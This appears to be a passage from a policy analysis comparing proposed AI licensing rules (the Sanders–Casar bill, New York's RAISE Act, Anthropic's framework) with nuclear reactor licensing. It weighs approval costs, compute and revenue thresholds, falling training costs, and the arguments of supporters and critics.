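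Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like nuclear construction. Building them takes concrete, cooling, power connections and thousands of workers, so a late change to security rules could mean redoing finished work. Another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. The ban would cover work already under way and upgrades to existing centres, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). An owner with a half-built centre would keep paying interest on it, much as utilities did on unfinished reactors.

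### Evaluators on site

Anthropic's embedded evaluators would be somewhat like the resident inspectors at American reactor sites, where workers spent some of their time waiting for inspections.

Evaluators need not hold up a training run in the same way, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and an evaluator can test a copy while the run continues. Rules that required the run to stop until the model passed would cost much more. A $1 billion run that lasts 100 days uses about $10 million of computing a day, so a one-week halt would waste up to $70 million unless the developer used the chips for something else.

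The Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department complete access to developers' digital systems and buildings, according to Wilkins. Access alone doesn't stop work, so the cost would depend on whether inspectors could order a halt and how often they did. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether to halt work, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

Inspectors may also save money by finding faults sooner. If they found a dangerous ability a tenth of the way through a $1 billion training run, the developer could avoid spending up to $900 million on computing that it might later have to repeat. There are no data yet on whether such savings would exceed the cost of the interruptions.

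### Would a given capability cost more?

The closest equivalent in AI to a rising cost per kilowatt is a rise in the cost of reaching, or using, a given level of ability. Larger training runs alone would not amount to negative learning, because developers could make fewer, larger runs while the cost of each level of ability kept falling.

These costs are now falling very fast. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs it, estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in December 2024 at about $4,500 per puzzle. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, over 8,000 times less.

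That example is extreme, because o3 was an experimental system using an enormous amount of computing, and developers have since worked hard on this kind of puzzle. It also measures the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the price of computing stayed the same, the cost of training to that level would fall by about 65% a year.

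At that rate, technical progress would offset a licence that added 10% to the cost of a training run in about five weeks, and one that doubled the cost in eight months. New requirements would have to nearly triple training costs every year for the cost of a given ability to keep rising. If they added 9% a year, the yearly rise in the 1986 federal estimate for American reactors, the cost of a given ability would still fall by about 61% a year.

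A fixed approval cost would slow the fall in the total cost of training a model, and the effect would grow as training runs became cheaper. Suppose training a model with a given ability costs $100 million at first, then $10 million and eventually $1 million. If each run needs a $10 million approval, the totals are $110 million, $20 million and $11 million, so the developer's costs level off a little above $10 million. Anyone who wanted a cheap model would lose out, but the experience curve would flatten rather than turn upwards.

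Licensing might also, less directly, slow the 65% annual fall itself if it greatly reduced the number of runs, because much of the progress in efficiency comes from people trying things. The size of this effect would depend largely on whether small experiments need approval.

### Thresholds could keep runs small

Most proposals exempt small runs or small companies, which reverses the incentive near the limit. By the estimate above, a run of $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ operations costs about $146 million. Cutting it by just over 5% would bring it under a threshold of $10^{26}$, saving about $7 million in computing and the $10 million cost of approval. Many developers would accept a slightly weaker model to save that much. A developer planning a $1 billion run would have to shrink it to about a seventh of its size to avoid the same approval, which makes no commercial sense.

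A licensing threshold should cause training runs to cluster just below it and have little effect on the largest ones. The proposed rules for very small reactors could likewise lead vendors to shrink designs that slightly exceed a limit.

As training becomes more efficient, developers can more easily stay below the licensing threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a training run just under the threshold could, in about 27 months, match a run ten times larger today. Companies that follow the leaders could then reach today's frontier without needing a licence. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but more developers would then need approval and the queue would lengthen.

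Developers can also try to avoid the limit by dividing the work. New York's law prevents one way of doing this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The original version of the law covered distilled models with computing costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the amended definition has no such clause.

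Revenue thresholds depend on the size of the company instead. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up below both figures could train a very large model without being covered. That protects competition, but the start-up's model would be exempt even if it were dangerous.

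The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer couldn't avoid that definition just by using less computing. But nobody can be sure before a training run what the model will be able to do, so a regulator deciding whether to permit training would have to rely on a forecast.

### Supporters and critics

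Supporters argue, for example in a Common Dreams opinion article, that a licence is worth its cost because some harms leave nobody to compensate. In their view, insurance and lawsuits work only if a company can pay for the damage afterwards, which it couldn't do after a catastrophe, so the government has to test models before release and be able to stop them. This argument is strongest for models whose weights a developer intends to publish, because the developer can't take them back.

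Some supporters also want the delay. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told the Associated Press. If the purpose is to give researchers time to understand a system before anybody builds a stronger one, a six-month wait is a benefit, and calculating the lost revenue doesn't refute the case for it.

The most persistent objection to licensing is that it would protect the companies already ahead. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that it would concentrate the industry further, and that reliance on a few models would let one flaw affect many products. French reactors of a single design carried a similar risk. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) and *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) also warn about the effects on competition.

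At the frontier, the approval fee is a weak reason for this fear, since a newcomer that can raise $1 billion for a training run can probably raise another $10 million. Long or unpredictable reviews would do more harm, because an established company can live on income from its existing products while it waits and a newcomer may have none. Political approval could be worse still, because rivals could lobby against a newcomer. Under Jayapal's plan, a new company that reached a value of $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate. Her plan would also break up some of the largest companies by stopping them from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure those systems run on, so its overall effect on competition is hard to predict.

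Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that licensing could work, because more and more people would be able to afford to train powerful models. The price data support this. Falling costs make negative learning unlikely, but they would also make a licence harder to enforce.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but seldom on construction costs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

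Critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. They add that experts disagree about its risks and that it is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still give researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The comparison can also show which failed policies to avoid, or why a policy that succeeded for nuclear technology wouldn't work for AI.

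Hatz's sample probably favours that conclusion. She included only works that drew on nuclear history or theory and made recommendations for AI, so most of the writers must already have thought the comparison worthwhile. She also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely.

Her argument supports using reactor history to find possible side effects of licensing, but it isn't evidence that any of them would occur. A problem with reactors is a warning for AI only if its cause is also present in AI. Slow reviews and staff shortages could easily affect AI developers. Years of physical rework could affect data centre builders, but would hardly affect the people who train models.
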